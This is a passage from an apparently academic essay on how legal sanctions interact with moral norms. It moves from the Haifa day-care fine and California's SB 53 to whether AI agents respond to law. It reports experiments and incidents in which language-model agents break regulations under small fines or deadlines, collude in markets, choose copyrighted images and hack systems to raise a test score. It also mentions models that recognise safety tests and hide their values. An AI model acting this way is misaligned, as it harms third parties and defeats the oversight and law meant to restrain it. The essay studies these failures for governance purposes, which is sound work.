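In the earlier example, 1,000 firms could each gain between 0 and 100 from a harmful practice. A moral sanction of 60 deters 600 of them, and adding an expected legal sanction of 30 should raise that to 900. But if managers start to see the penalty as the price of the practice, and the moral sanction falls to 20, the two sanctions total only 50. Together they deter 500 firms, 100 fewer than the norm did alone. If each act causes harm of 1,000, the extra 100 acts cost society 94,500 after subtracting the firms' gains, and society also spends 50,000 on administering the law.

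### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being ten or more minutes late. The other four did not. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

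| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5 to 16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17 to 20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. It was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or a parking fine of 75 shekels, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

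They offer two main explanations, and their data cannot distinguish between them. One is that the fine displaced a sense of duty. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse. Once the centre charged for it, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. Suppose coming late would save a parent 15 shekels' worth of trouble but cause her 20 shekels' worth of guilt. She comes on time, but if a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, she comes late. When the centre then drops the fine, nothing deters her from coming late unless the guilt returns.

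A related experiment supports this explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and offered some of them a tiny extra payment for each correct answer. The people offered the extra payment did worse than those who weren't, perhaps because it made the test seem like a badly paid job rather than a favour to the experimenters.

The other explanation does not involve guilt. The contract had no terms about lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they remembered this after the fine ended.

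California's SB 53, one of the new AI statutes, could have a similar effect. A developer that once worried vaguely about how the state would react to a broken safety promise now knows the maximum penalty for each violation. Victims can still sue and other agencies can still investigate, so the developer could face worse than that penalty. Officials can limit the damage to the norm by making this clear.

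### Whether firms react like parents

Later studies of late parents found the opposite. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and had justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by its cost. Fines were higher for longer delays and for richer parents, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features, but they compare one town before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

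Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, recreated the Haifa conditions in an online survey. Fines reduced how often respondents expected to be late and did not make lateness seem more acceptable to them. Respondents only imagined picking up a child late and did not have to face a tired teacher, so the survey is weaker evidence about guilt than about money.

Short and Toffel found that factories followed through on their promises less often when they had made them under threat, which may be an example of crowding out in firms. Armour and colleagues, however, found that larger fines did not change firms' loss of reputation, which suggests that investors did not regard a larger fine as making up for the misconduct.

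Law has little to crowd out where a social sanction hardly exists, as with customers' disapproval of a firm that harms only strangers. The greater concern is that law could weaken the consciences of AI developers' employees. An engineer who refuses to release an untested model because people might get hurt may find it harder to object once the legal department has estimated the fine and budgeted for it.

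Lawmakers can design a penalty to look less like a price. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, Rasmusen (2015) recalls a distinction the economist George Stigler suggested to him. A charge is a price if people may repeat the act as often as they like if they pay, as with parking tickets, and a penalty if repeat offenders are punished more harshly, as with speeding. By this test, New York's RAISE Act imposes a penalty, because its maximum rises after a first violation. California's maximum stays the same, so it looks more like a price.

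### What a law reveals about other people

*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) presents a mathematical model that explains when law and reputation reinforce each other. In the model, each person decides whether to make a sacrifice that benefits others. He considers how much he cares about them, what the law will pay or charge him, and how his choice will affect what others think of him.

What people think of a firm depends on how common its behaviour is. If only 5 developers in 100 let outsiders test their models, those 5 earn honour because they seem unusually careful. If 95 do, the 5 that refuse suffer stigma. Legal incentives have less effect when honour is the motive, because acting becomes less of a distinction as more firms do it. They have more effect when stigma is the motive, because the firms that still refuse look worse as others comply. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that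 incentives should usually be largest when both choices are common and neither honour nor stigma is strong. A subsidy for electric cars, for example, should first rise and then fall as the cars become more common.

In this basic model, a stronger incentive never reduces compliance overall. A result like the one in Haifa requires a further assumption, such as that people differ in how much they care about money and reputation.

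Bénabou and Tirole then assume that lawmakers know something the public does not. If people are unsure how well others behave, a severe penalty suggests that many would misbehave without it, while a mild one suggests that nearly everyone complies anyway. If people are instead unsure how harmful an act is, a severe penalty suggests that the harm is large, and those who care about others become more careful. Bénabou and Tirole therefore recommend softer laws where a law mainly reveals how people behave, and tougher ones where it mainly reveals how harmful an act is. These adjustments matter only when penalties are expensive to impose. Otherwise lawmakers could get the behaviour they want by setting the right penalty, whatever people inferred from it.

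In an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), which Bénabou and Tirole summarise, pairs of players did well only if both made an effort. When the experimenters imposed heavy penalties for shirking, effort rose. But when the penalties came from a third party who had watched an earlier round, players who had worked hard took them as a sign that their partners had not, and worked less.

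The public's main uncertainty about AI is how dangerous the systems are, which would favour tough penalties. But the model assumes that lawmakers are better informed than the people they regulate. AI developers usually know more about their systems than any legislature does, so they would learn little about the danger from a statute. Their customers, investors and new recruits might learn more if they believed the legislature had acted on evidence and not in response to lobbying by a rival industry.

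### How a law can strengthen disapproval

Legal scholars use the term expressive law for the idea that a law can change behaviour by changing what people believe as well as by threatening them. Cass Sunstein argued in 1996 that laws can shift a society's norms by expressing its values. Robert Cooter added that where people behave well only if they expect others to, a law can improve behaviour across a society by changing those expectations.

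In *The Expressive Powers of Law*, which Rasmusen reviews, Richard McAdams emphasises coordination and information. A law that requires motorists to drive on the right works mainly because each then expects the others to do so. If everyone else drove on the left, a sensible driver would do the same despite the risk of a ticket. People can also learn from a law that an act is more harmful, or less popular, than they had thought.

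In the example of 1,000 firms, a law that raised the moral sanction from 60 to 80 and added an expected legal sanction of 30 would bring the total sanction to 110. No firm gains more than 100, so the law would deter all of them, including the 100 firms it would not deter if the moral sanction stayed at 60.

Some experiments and surveys support the idea. According to Bénabou and Tirole, Tyran and Feld (2006) tested a penalty too small to deter people from leaving others to pay for a shared benefit. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the players voted for it, largely because each player then expected the others to contribute more. Galbiati and colleagues (2021) found that after the British government introduced its Covid lockdown, many more people believed that most others approved of such measures. The drop in people's movements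 was linked to this change in belief rather than to the rules themselves, which the police enforced only weakly.

A precise rule can also make disapproval more definite. Bénabou and Tirole note that Lane and colleagues found a jump in stigma at legal thresholds such as speed limits, although driving just above the limit is hardly more dangerous than driving just below it. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident could work the same way. A developer that reports on the sixteenth day has broken the rule, whereas outsiders could disagree about whether it reported "promptly".

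Frederick Schauer, in the other book that Rasmusen reviews, doubts that these effects matter much. He accepts that some people look to the law to learn what is right, but thinks most will not change their behaviour without a threat. Rasmusen also sees coercion as the main way law works, though he allows that much law has other functions. For frontier developers, Schauer's doubt is strongest when a breach would gain them billions. A change in public opinion is more likely to influence cheap decisions, such as whether to keep an incident log.

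### Laws that too many people break

Acemoglu and Jackson argue for tightening laws gradually, using a model of who reports violations. Each person chooses how much to engage in a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a partner at random. The law limits how much of the behaviour is allowed. A violator pays a fine only if the state detects the violation itself or his partner reports him. Partners want to report violations because the behaviour harms them, but only those who obey the law themselves can do so safely.

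Suppose the state detects 10 percent of violations, and the violator's partner reports the others if that partner obeys the law. If 80 percent of people obey, a violator has an 82 percent chance of being caught. With a fine of 100, he expects to pay 82, so a person who would gain 50 from breaking the law obeys it. If only 20 percent obey, the expected fine falls to 28 and the same person breaks the law. His violation leaves one fewer person able to report others. The same law and fine can produce either general obedience or general disobedience.

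If the limit is far below what most people already do, many break it at once and people largely stop reporting violations. Tightening the limit in steps avoids this. In a column on their research, Acemoglu and Jackson cite smoking bans, which began in restaurants, cinemas and bars, then spread to offices, changing norms along the way. But gradual change is not always necessary. They also cite American civil rights laws, which quickly changed seemingly entrenched norms in the South.

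A law that is too strict can also weaken other laws. If a drug law makes criminals of half a neighbourhood, its residents may not tell the police about thefts or gangs. AI law could create the same problem if it required developers to report every time an agent contacted an unapproved website, and all of them missed some. An engineer who knew that a rival had concealed a serious break-in might then keep quiet for fear that inspectors would check his own company's logs next. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring reports only of serious incidents at first, or by offering an amnesty for minor lapses to anyone who reports a major one.

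Law is more likely to work on AI developers than on smugglers or duellists, who deal mostly with other law-breakers. AI developers work with cloud providers, auditors and business customers, most of whom have no similar violations to hide. SB 53 is also close to existing practice. Most leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one and follow it did not immediately make many of them law-breakers.

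### When a rule destroys a signal

Government can also weaken a norm by encouraging the behaviour it is based on. In the example of the employer who infers that married workers are steady, Posner and Rasmusen assume that 90 percent of workers are steady and 10 percent wild. Suppose steady workers produce 100 and wild ones 70, and marriage is as bad for a wild worker as losing 40. Employers pay married workers 100 and single ones 70. A wild worker would earn only 30 more by marrying, which is less than the 40 he would lose, so he stays single and employers can tell that he is wild.

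If the government now pays a marriage subsidy of 20, the wild workers marry too. Employers can no longer tell them from the steady workers, and competition leads employers to pay every married worker the average of 97. The subsidy doesn't make anyone steadier, and it can even reduce output, because employers no longer know which workers to put in jobs that need steadiness. A tax that ended marriage, or a ban on considering marital status in hiring, would also destroy the signal. Posner and Rasmusen use the example to show the danger of interfering with norms whose purpose officials do not understand.

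Publishing a safety framework was once a signal of this kind. When Anthropic published the first one, no law required it to, and a less careful company might not have bothered. California now requires every large frontier developer to publish one, so a customer learns nothing from a developer's compliance.

The loss is modest because the signal was never very reliable. A developer could send it by writing a vague document, and published frameworks received low grades. Customers and employees can still compare what the frameworks promise, and those promises are more credible because SB 53 penalises large developers that break them. Careful developers can also distinguish themselves by doing more than the law requires.

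### Mistakes and outdated rules

The cost of running a law, *c* in the formula, includes penalties imposed on innocent people. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous and an official test misclassifies 10 percent of both dangerous and safe models. On average, the test will identify 4.5 dangerous models and fail 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the developers penalised will have done nothing wrong. These errors also weaken the informational sanction, because a customer who hears that a model has failed should still think it is probably safe.

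Existing laws give developers some protection against mistaken penalties. SB 53 does not penalise a developer for an inaccurate statement about risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. However, these exceptions also give careless developers arguments to use in court.

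Punishing mistaken accusations too heavily can weaken the enforcement of norms. Posner and Rasmusen warn that if the penalty for slander is too high, people become afraid to gossip in case they have the story slightly wrong, and gossip is how many violators are punished. An employee of an AI developer may likewise stay silent because he has seen only part of the evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report to the authorities, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's conduct poses a catastrophic danger, so they don't need to be certain.

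Rules also go out of date, and California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 training operations may too. If each year developers need a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability, a model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train this year will take 0.5 × 10^26 next year. It will then fall below the threshold in both laws, although it will be just as dangerous.

One response is to make the threshold easy to change. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold without new legislation, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Another is to require each developer to follow its own published framework, which it can revise as the technology changes. SB 53 does this for large developers, which must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

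But a developer that can rewrite the rule can also weaken it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, citing competition. The timing alone is not evidence that the law played a part, but the law had given developers more reason to remove promises from their frameworks. A fixed minimum that developers can exceed but not remove would reduce this problem.

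### Capture and compliance costs

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry has so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because officials depend on developers for information and expertise. If Congress later gave legal force to the standards that signatories of the White House Accord are to set for themselves, those companies would in effect have written the law that regulates them.

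Developers could push for weak standards, which would let them claim official approval for what they already do, or for expensive ones, which would keep out smaller competitors and create the "moat" that the FTC's chairman fears. Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by requiring an agency to publish the evidence for each standard and consult experts whom developers do not pay. Relying on norms instead would not avoid the problem, because industries can also use their own norms against outsiders, as the diamond dealers did when they expelled a member for publishing prices.

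Compliance costs burden small firms most, even when a law is written in good faith, so California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exemption gives developers just below the threshold a reason to stay there. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $499 million would lose money by adding $2 million in revenue. It could not avoid the duties by splitting into two companies, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, but it might postpone a sale until January to stay below the threshold for the year.

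SB 53 still places some duties on smaller developers. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model need not publish a safety framework, but must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical incidents. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties risks little more than disapproval.

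## Which assumptions fail when the actor is an AI agent

A company that buys its supplies through an AI agent keeps whatever the agent saves and pays any resulting fine, so Shavell's two conditions apply to it just as if a clerk had placed the order. So far, the law has held companies responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that ruling and reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

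The theory of law and norms is harder to apply to the agent itself, because it was written for actors who weigh sanctions themselves, which AI agents may not do. Nobody at the company may be watching when an agent chooses a supplier or finds a gap in a network filter. The company may not even know that the agent is running. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have staff who use agents without approval. In such cases, a fine on the company helps only if it leads somebody to choose, train or supervise the agent differently. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) distinguishes "actor governance", which regulates the companies, from "agent governance", which builds the rules into the AI system.

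### Seven assumptions

The table compares a person, a corporation and an AI agent on seven assumptions of the theory. Engineers or legislators could fix a failure that comes from present design, but not a failure of principle.

| Assumption about the actor | Person | Corporation | AI agent | Principle or present design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the act | Keeps the money | Its owners keep the profit | Its operator keeps the money | Design |
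| Feels guilt | Usually | Only through its staff | Unknown | Feeling is disputed; a restraint that works like guilt is a matter of design |
| Cares about disapproval | Usually | When customers may leave | Reacts to reports about others, but often has no reputation | Design |
| Has wealth or liberty to lose | Both | Wealth and licences | Neither | Partly principle |
| Can be identified and stopped | Has one body | Is registered, and a court can close it | May run as many copies | Identifying it is a matter of design; stopping copies outside anyone's control is not |
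| Learns norms through upbringing | Yes | Through the people it hires | Through training instead | Design |
| Acts slowly enough for courts | Usually | Usually | Often not | Design |

An agent that saves its company $2,400 receives none of the money. Its instructions and training determine what it pursues, such as the test score OpenAI's agents were trying to get when they broke into Hugging Face. A legislator can set a fine above a company's gain because both are in dollars, but nobody knows how large a fine would outweigh a test score for an agent.

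Agents may also do harm that does not serve their own goals. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents competed for points called karma by choosing content to post. Nine would have finished with more karma if they had avoided harmful content. A selfish but rational competitor would have avoided it, so the theory's account of temptation does not explain what those nine agents did.

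Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could feel guilt. Deterrence only requires a disposition that affects behavior as guilt does, but an agent's own statements are poor evidence that it has one. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the responsibility that agents attributed for joint decisions was largely unrelated to how far they had compromised.

Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2026) argue that when a law fails to stop everybody, the guilt and shame of those who break it add to the harm it does to society, and that repealing it can sometimes leave society better off. If AI agents have no feelings, a developer could give an agent the strongest possible aversion to breaking a rule, and unlike a guilty person, the agent would not suffer when it broke the rule anyway.

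Disapproval has little effect on an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last. Developers could give it a lasting identity and a public record, but it would still be hard to tell whether the agent was responding to the audience or to the prospect of a penalty. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these influences. Some agents in a debate were told that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, and others were told that researchers were the intended audience but nobody was monitoring.

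AI systems are not currently legal persons, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. A legislature could change that and let agents hold money, which courts could then take away. But a fine would deter only an agent that pursued money. The threat of shutdown would deter only an agent that tried to stay running, and most people would rather not build one. The assumption that punishment deters therefore fails partly in principle, because the trait that would make the punishment work also makes the agent more dangerous.

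It can also be unclear whom to punish, because one company may develop a model, another may run it, and a customer may give it instructions. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. A register could record that. Prison stops a burglar partly because he can't be copied, whereas an agent is harder to stop if copies of it are running on computers that neither its developer nor the police control.

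A court can reasonably take years to decide a fraud case if the fraudster does little more damage in the meantime, but an AI agent can place thousands of orders before anyone files a complaint. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days in July, and California sued four months later. A company can slow its agents down by requiring a person to approve each step, but speed is one of the main reasons to use them.

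### Shavell's amoral individuals

Shavell's amoral individuals feel no guilt, but they obey the law because they fear its sanctions, as Holmes's bad man does.

Sanctions may not deter an AI agent that has no money or liberty to lose, which would make it harder to control than an amoral person. But it may also obey a rule that carries no sanction, which an amoral person would not do. Experiments with language models have found some of both behaviors.

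### Rules and fines in a purchasing test

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800. The cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver. The system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) told the assistant to watch costs but also mentioned a state environmental regulation.

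The researchers worded the regulation as a command to use certified suppliers, stated only that it existed, or said it was not mandatory. They also varied the enforcement. In the weakest case, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which equaled the savings from using the cheapest supplier. They ran each request 25 times. The table shows how often six of the models complied.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Statement, no fine mentioned | Statement, small fine |
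|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

Holmes's bad man would ask what happened to people who broke the regulation. Ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time when no penalty was mentioned. When they were told that the penalty was small and unlikely, several behaved much more like the bad man. Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, as deterrence theory predicts.

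Okamoto and colleagues compare the small fine to the Haifa day-care fine, suggesting that it may have acted as a price. Alternatively, the models may have inferred from the fine that the consequences were mild. The researchers mentioned the amount and the low chance of an audit together, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

Averaged over all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. Penalizing a company can therefore change how its agents behave, because the company can obey the law much more often by choosing a different model.

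Social cues also had large effects. When the regulation was a plain statement with a small fine, telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 percent. Under the same conditions, an urgent deadline cut compliance to zero in ten models and to 9 percent or less in the other two. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100 percent, but no other model got above 45 percent.

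In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the agents mentioned the regulation in their explanations. People who break rules often hide it, so an auditor may find it easier to catch an agent this open than a dishonest clerk.

This test involved no real toner purchases or fines. The models were told to save money, most were open models rather than the leading commercial ones, and a percentage based on 25 runs can easily be off by 10 points. The results are better evidence that wording and pressure matter than they are of how often a company's agents break the law.

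### A comparison with people

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared how eleven models and 176 people chose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations. Half the pictures were copyrighted and half were free to use. They looked alike, but their file information listed the copyright status. The table shows how often people and models chose a copyrighted picture. Each range covers the three tasks and, for the models, every model in the group.

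| Instruction | People | Seven closed models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry | 33–39% | 40–48% | 48–55% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

When nobody mentioned copyright, the best models avoided copyrighted pictures about as well as people did. The closed models did better than people when the user dismissed the law, perhaps because the mention of licences prompted them to check. But when told to respect copyright, people almost always did so, whereas even the best models chose a copyrighted picture about one time in ten. Each human figure probably comes from only about 15 people, so small differences mean little.

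Many of the violations look more like carelessness than temptation. Hui and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that the agent had never opened the file information in about 45. A fine might make a careless employee check next time, but an agent has to be instructed or trained to check.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested agents on ordinary requests in six areas of EU law. Giving agents the text of the relevant rule helped but did not ensure full compliance, and larger models did not comply more than smaller ones.

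### Penalties that agents incur

The purchasing test only described fines. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that imposed penalties on agents running competing firms. Two agents repeatedly decided how much of several products to sell, and they could raise their profits by dividing the market between them. A written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. When a monitoring system checked the market results for collusion and applied penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of 90 runs to 5.6 percent.

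This is the best evidence here that sanctions can control agents. It fits the theory because the agents were pursuing profit and the penalties made collusion less attractive. However, the monitor could see everything the firms sold, which a real competition authority usually cannot. The researchers were also testing their own system.

In public goods games, players contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. People usually contribute more when they can punish those who give little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such increase for language models of any size tested.

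*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. The best conventional models nearly all joined the group with sanctions, and Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. But people punished others 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished as often as it rewarded. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment with the same choice in which models trained to reason joined the group without sanctions and exploited it, so more reasoning does not necessarily make an agent more cooperative.

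*MemeEconomy* provides good evidence that removing posts as a penalty did not stop agents from choosing harmful content, but not that it made them choose it more often. Agents chose harmful content 63.3 percent of the time after a post had been removed and 34.5 percent of the time after a round without a removal. This difference may arise because the agents that choose harmful content most often also have the most posts removed. Suppose one agent always has a 90 percent chance of choosing harmful content and another a 10 percent chance, and moderators remove a quarter of harmful posts. Harmful choices would then follow 82 percent of removals and 45 percent of rounds without a removal, even though neither agent changed its behavior in response to removals.

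Language models do predict that punishment deters people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model simulating the inhabitants of several countries had them commit less crime when it described punishment as more severe. But a model can accurately describe people's fear of prison without behaving as if it shared that fear.

### Training as moral education

One could argue that AI agents do not need to fear the law because training can instill norms in them better than moral education does in people. A developer trains a model once, whereas parents have to teach each child separately. If instilling a norm costs $10 million and a million copies of the model run, the cost is $10 per copy, and further copies add nothing to the total.

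Training may also instil more detailed norms than the broad ones in Kaplow and Shavell's model of guilt, because an AI model can learn from a long document with many exceptions. Kolt and colleagues explain that developers commonly have people or other AI systems rate a model's answers against written principles, then adjust the model to produce higher-rated answers. Unlike parents, developers can also test the trained model thousands of times before release.

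In principle, a machine can follow rules without fearing punishment. Constant and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that has to decide whether to cross a solid line to make way for an emergency vehicle. The law changes which outcome the car prefers in each situation, so the car needs no threat of a fine. But this was a small model built for one traffic problem, and it doesn't show how well the approach would work for a general-purpose agent.

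The purchasing test offers some support for the argument. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 obeyed the command at least 90 percent of the time at every level of enforcement, so they complied even without a large fine. The closed models in the copyright test also resisted users who told them to ignore licences.

But training has been unreliable. Models with similar training differed greatly in the purchasing test, and developers' descriptions of their methods did not predict which would comply. Almost every model failed to comply when it faced a deadline. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems still mislead and manipulate users, can recognise safety tests, and sometimes conceal that they have not adopted the values their developers intended. A child may also behave well only when an adult is watching, but a model's flaw is repeated in every copy its developer sells.

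Developers may also lack the incentive to instil the right norms. Like the employer in Posner and Rasmusen's hiring game, their customers will want an agent that does not steal from them, but may prefer one that is less careful about strangers. If a customer's purchasing agent chooses an uncertified supplier, the customer saves money while other people bear the pollution.

Instilling norms through training therefore probably takes less effort than doing so through childhood, but there is little evidence yet that it is more reliable. Better evidence would come from testing agents under pressure, on laws and situations absent from their training, and without signs that they are being tested. *EU-Agent-Bench* keeps some of its questions private for this purpose. The argument would be much stronger if agents obeyed the law in such tests at least as often as people doing the same work. It would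 be wrong if agents kept failing as developers improved their training, or obeyed mainly when they detected a test.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 offices each employ a different buyer, and each buyer has a 1 percent chance of breaking a safety rule in a given month. About 10 will break it, and it is very unlikely that 100 will. Now suppose all the offices use copies of one model, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy break the rule. The expected number of violations is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

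If each violation does $1,000 of harm regardless of how many others occur, expected harm is $10,000 in both cases. But harm often grows faster than the number of violations. If one hospital's purchasing agent cancels a drug order, neighbouring hospitals can lend it supplies, but they cannot if their own agents have all cancelled their orders too.

To see how much this matters, suppose *N* violations do harm of $1,000 × *N*². With *n* copies, a probability *p* that each breaks the rule, and a correlation *ρ* between any two copies, the average value of *N*² is

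$$n^2p^2 + np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

| Correlation between copies | Expected violations | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0.11 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | $1.1 million |
| 1 | 10 | $10 million |

Even a modest correlation makes the expected harm ten times as large. A lawmaker who multiplied the average harm of one violation by the number of violations would underestimate the harm and might wrongly conclude that a law was not worth its cost.

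Correlation also weakens liability. Suppose each violation does $1 million of harm and the company that supplies the model has assets of $100 million. If violations are independent, the company can almost certainly pay for all of them, so its expected payment is $10 million, the same as the expected harm. If all the copies fail together, there is a 1 percent chance of $1 billion in harm, and the company can pay for only a tenth of it. Its expected payment falls to $1 million, although the expected harm is still $10 million.

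Copies do not always act alike, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. Given the same command and small fine each time, Gemini 3 Flash broke the rule in about two-thirds of its runs. But a shared pressure can make copies act alike. When Okamoto and colleagues combined a plainly stated rule and a small fine with a deadline, ten of the twelve models broke the rule every time. If every office faced a real deadline at the end of the financial year, most copies might break the rule in the same week.

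The formula for when law is worth adding assumes that people and firms gain different amounts from the sanctioned conduct, so a slightly larger sanction deters a few more of them. If copies of an AI agent all respond to a penalty in the same way, it may deter none of them until it reaches a certain level, and then deter them all.

Copies of an AI agent are also poor checks on one another. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 percent of violations will together miss only 1 percent, but two copies with the same blind spot may still miss 10 percent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier warnings that correlated failures could affect both AI agents and the AI systems that oversee them.

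The same uniformity makes mistakes easier to correct. A developer who finds a flaw in a model can fix it in every copy they control, whereas punishing one careless driver leaves the others on the road.

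## Proposals for bringing AI agents under law

Suppose a manufacturer tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 10,000 pumps by the end of the month for less than $1 million. The cheapest lawful offer is $1.2 million. A foreign company makes similar pumps for much less, but government trade sanctions forbid anyone to buy from it. To meet its target, the agent orders the banned pumps through an intermediary for $900,000, and nobody at the manufacturer notices.

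The manufacturer has saved $300,000, and the agent has nothing a court could take away. Some legal scholars would make the manufacturer pay regardless of what it knew. Others would design the agent to refuse the purchase, give it property it could lose, or enter it in a register that shows who is responsible for it.

### Making companies answer for their agents

The simplest approach is to punish the people and companies that use the agent, since they do have something to lose. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, and several scholars would extend this rule to AI agents.

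However, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out a gap in vicarious liability. An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and many wrongs require a mental state such as intent. If an AI agent cannot intend anything, the manufacturer might escape liability by having the agent do what would be a legal wrong if a clerk did it.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two legal scholars, would close this gap with objective standards, which ask how a reasonable person would have behaved rather than what anyone was thinking. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, they say that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not generally lower a person's duty of care. If a careful human buyer would have asked who made the pumps, the manufacturer would be liable because its agent did not ask. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if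 the agent had asked and the intermediary had lied.

American trade sanctions already work partly this way. The Treasury can fine a company for a banned purchase without proving that anyone knew about it, although a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. For a purchase this large, the maximum civil fine under the main sanctions statute is twice the value of the deal, or $1.8 million. A manufacturer that saves $300,000 therefore has a financial reason to control its agent if it thinks it has more than a one-in-six chance of paying that fine.

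The manufacturer could still object that nobody can foresee everything an AI agent will do. Blycha and colleagues answer that a company only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and that published incidents have made agents' unauthorised actions foreseeable. But they warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless the companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

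More seriously, liability deters only violations that somebody is likely to detect. It may even encourage companies to use what O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", agents that loyally break the law for their owners when they expect to get away with it. Suppose the chance of detection is 10 percent, so that a fine of just over $3 million would deter the purchase. If a henchman could reduce that chance to 1 percent by splitting the order among several intermediaries, the fine would have to exceed $30 million.

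The state could respond by punishing companies for having such agents. One rule that O'Keefe and colleagues consider would prohibit knowingly possessing an agent that isn't designed to follow the law. An inspector could then give the agent a test order and see whether it broke the trade ban, without uncovering a real purchase. But liability would be a weak restraint on government AI agents, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this the most important reason not to rely on liability alone.

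### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that are loyal to their owners only within the law. Such an agent would have a built-in disposition to obey the law, which would function as conscience does in people. The purchasing agent would find out who made the pumps, refuse to order them and report that it could not meet its target lawfully.

Legal scholars used to doubt that AI agents could follow the law, because they assumed that programmers would have to translate every law into computer code. But language models can read laws as legislators wrote them. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, and an agent can look up a rule it fails to recall.

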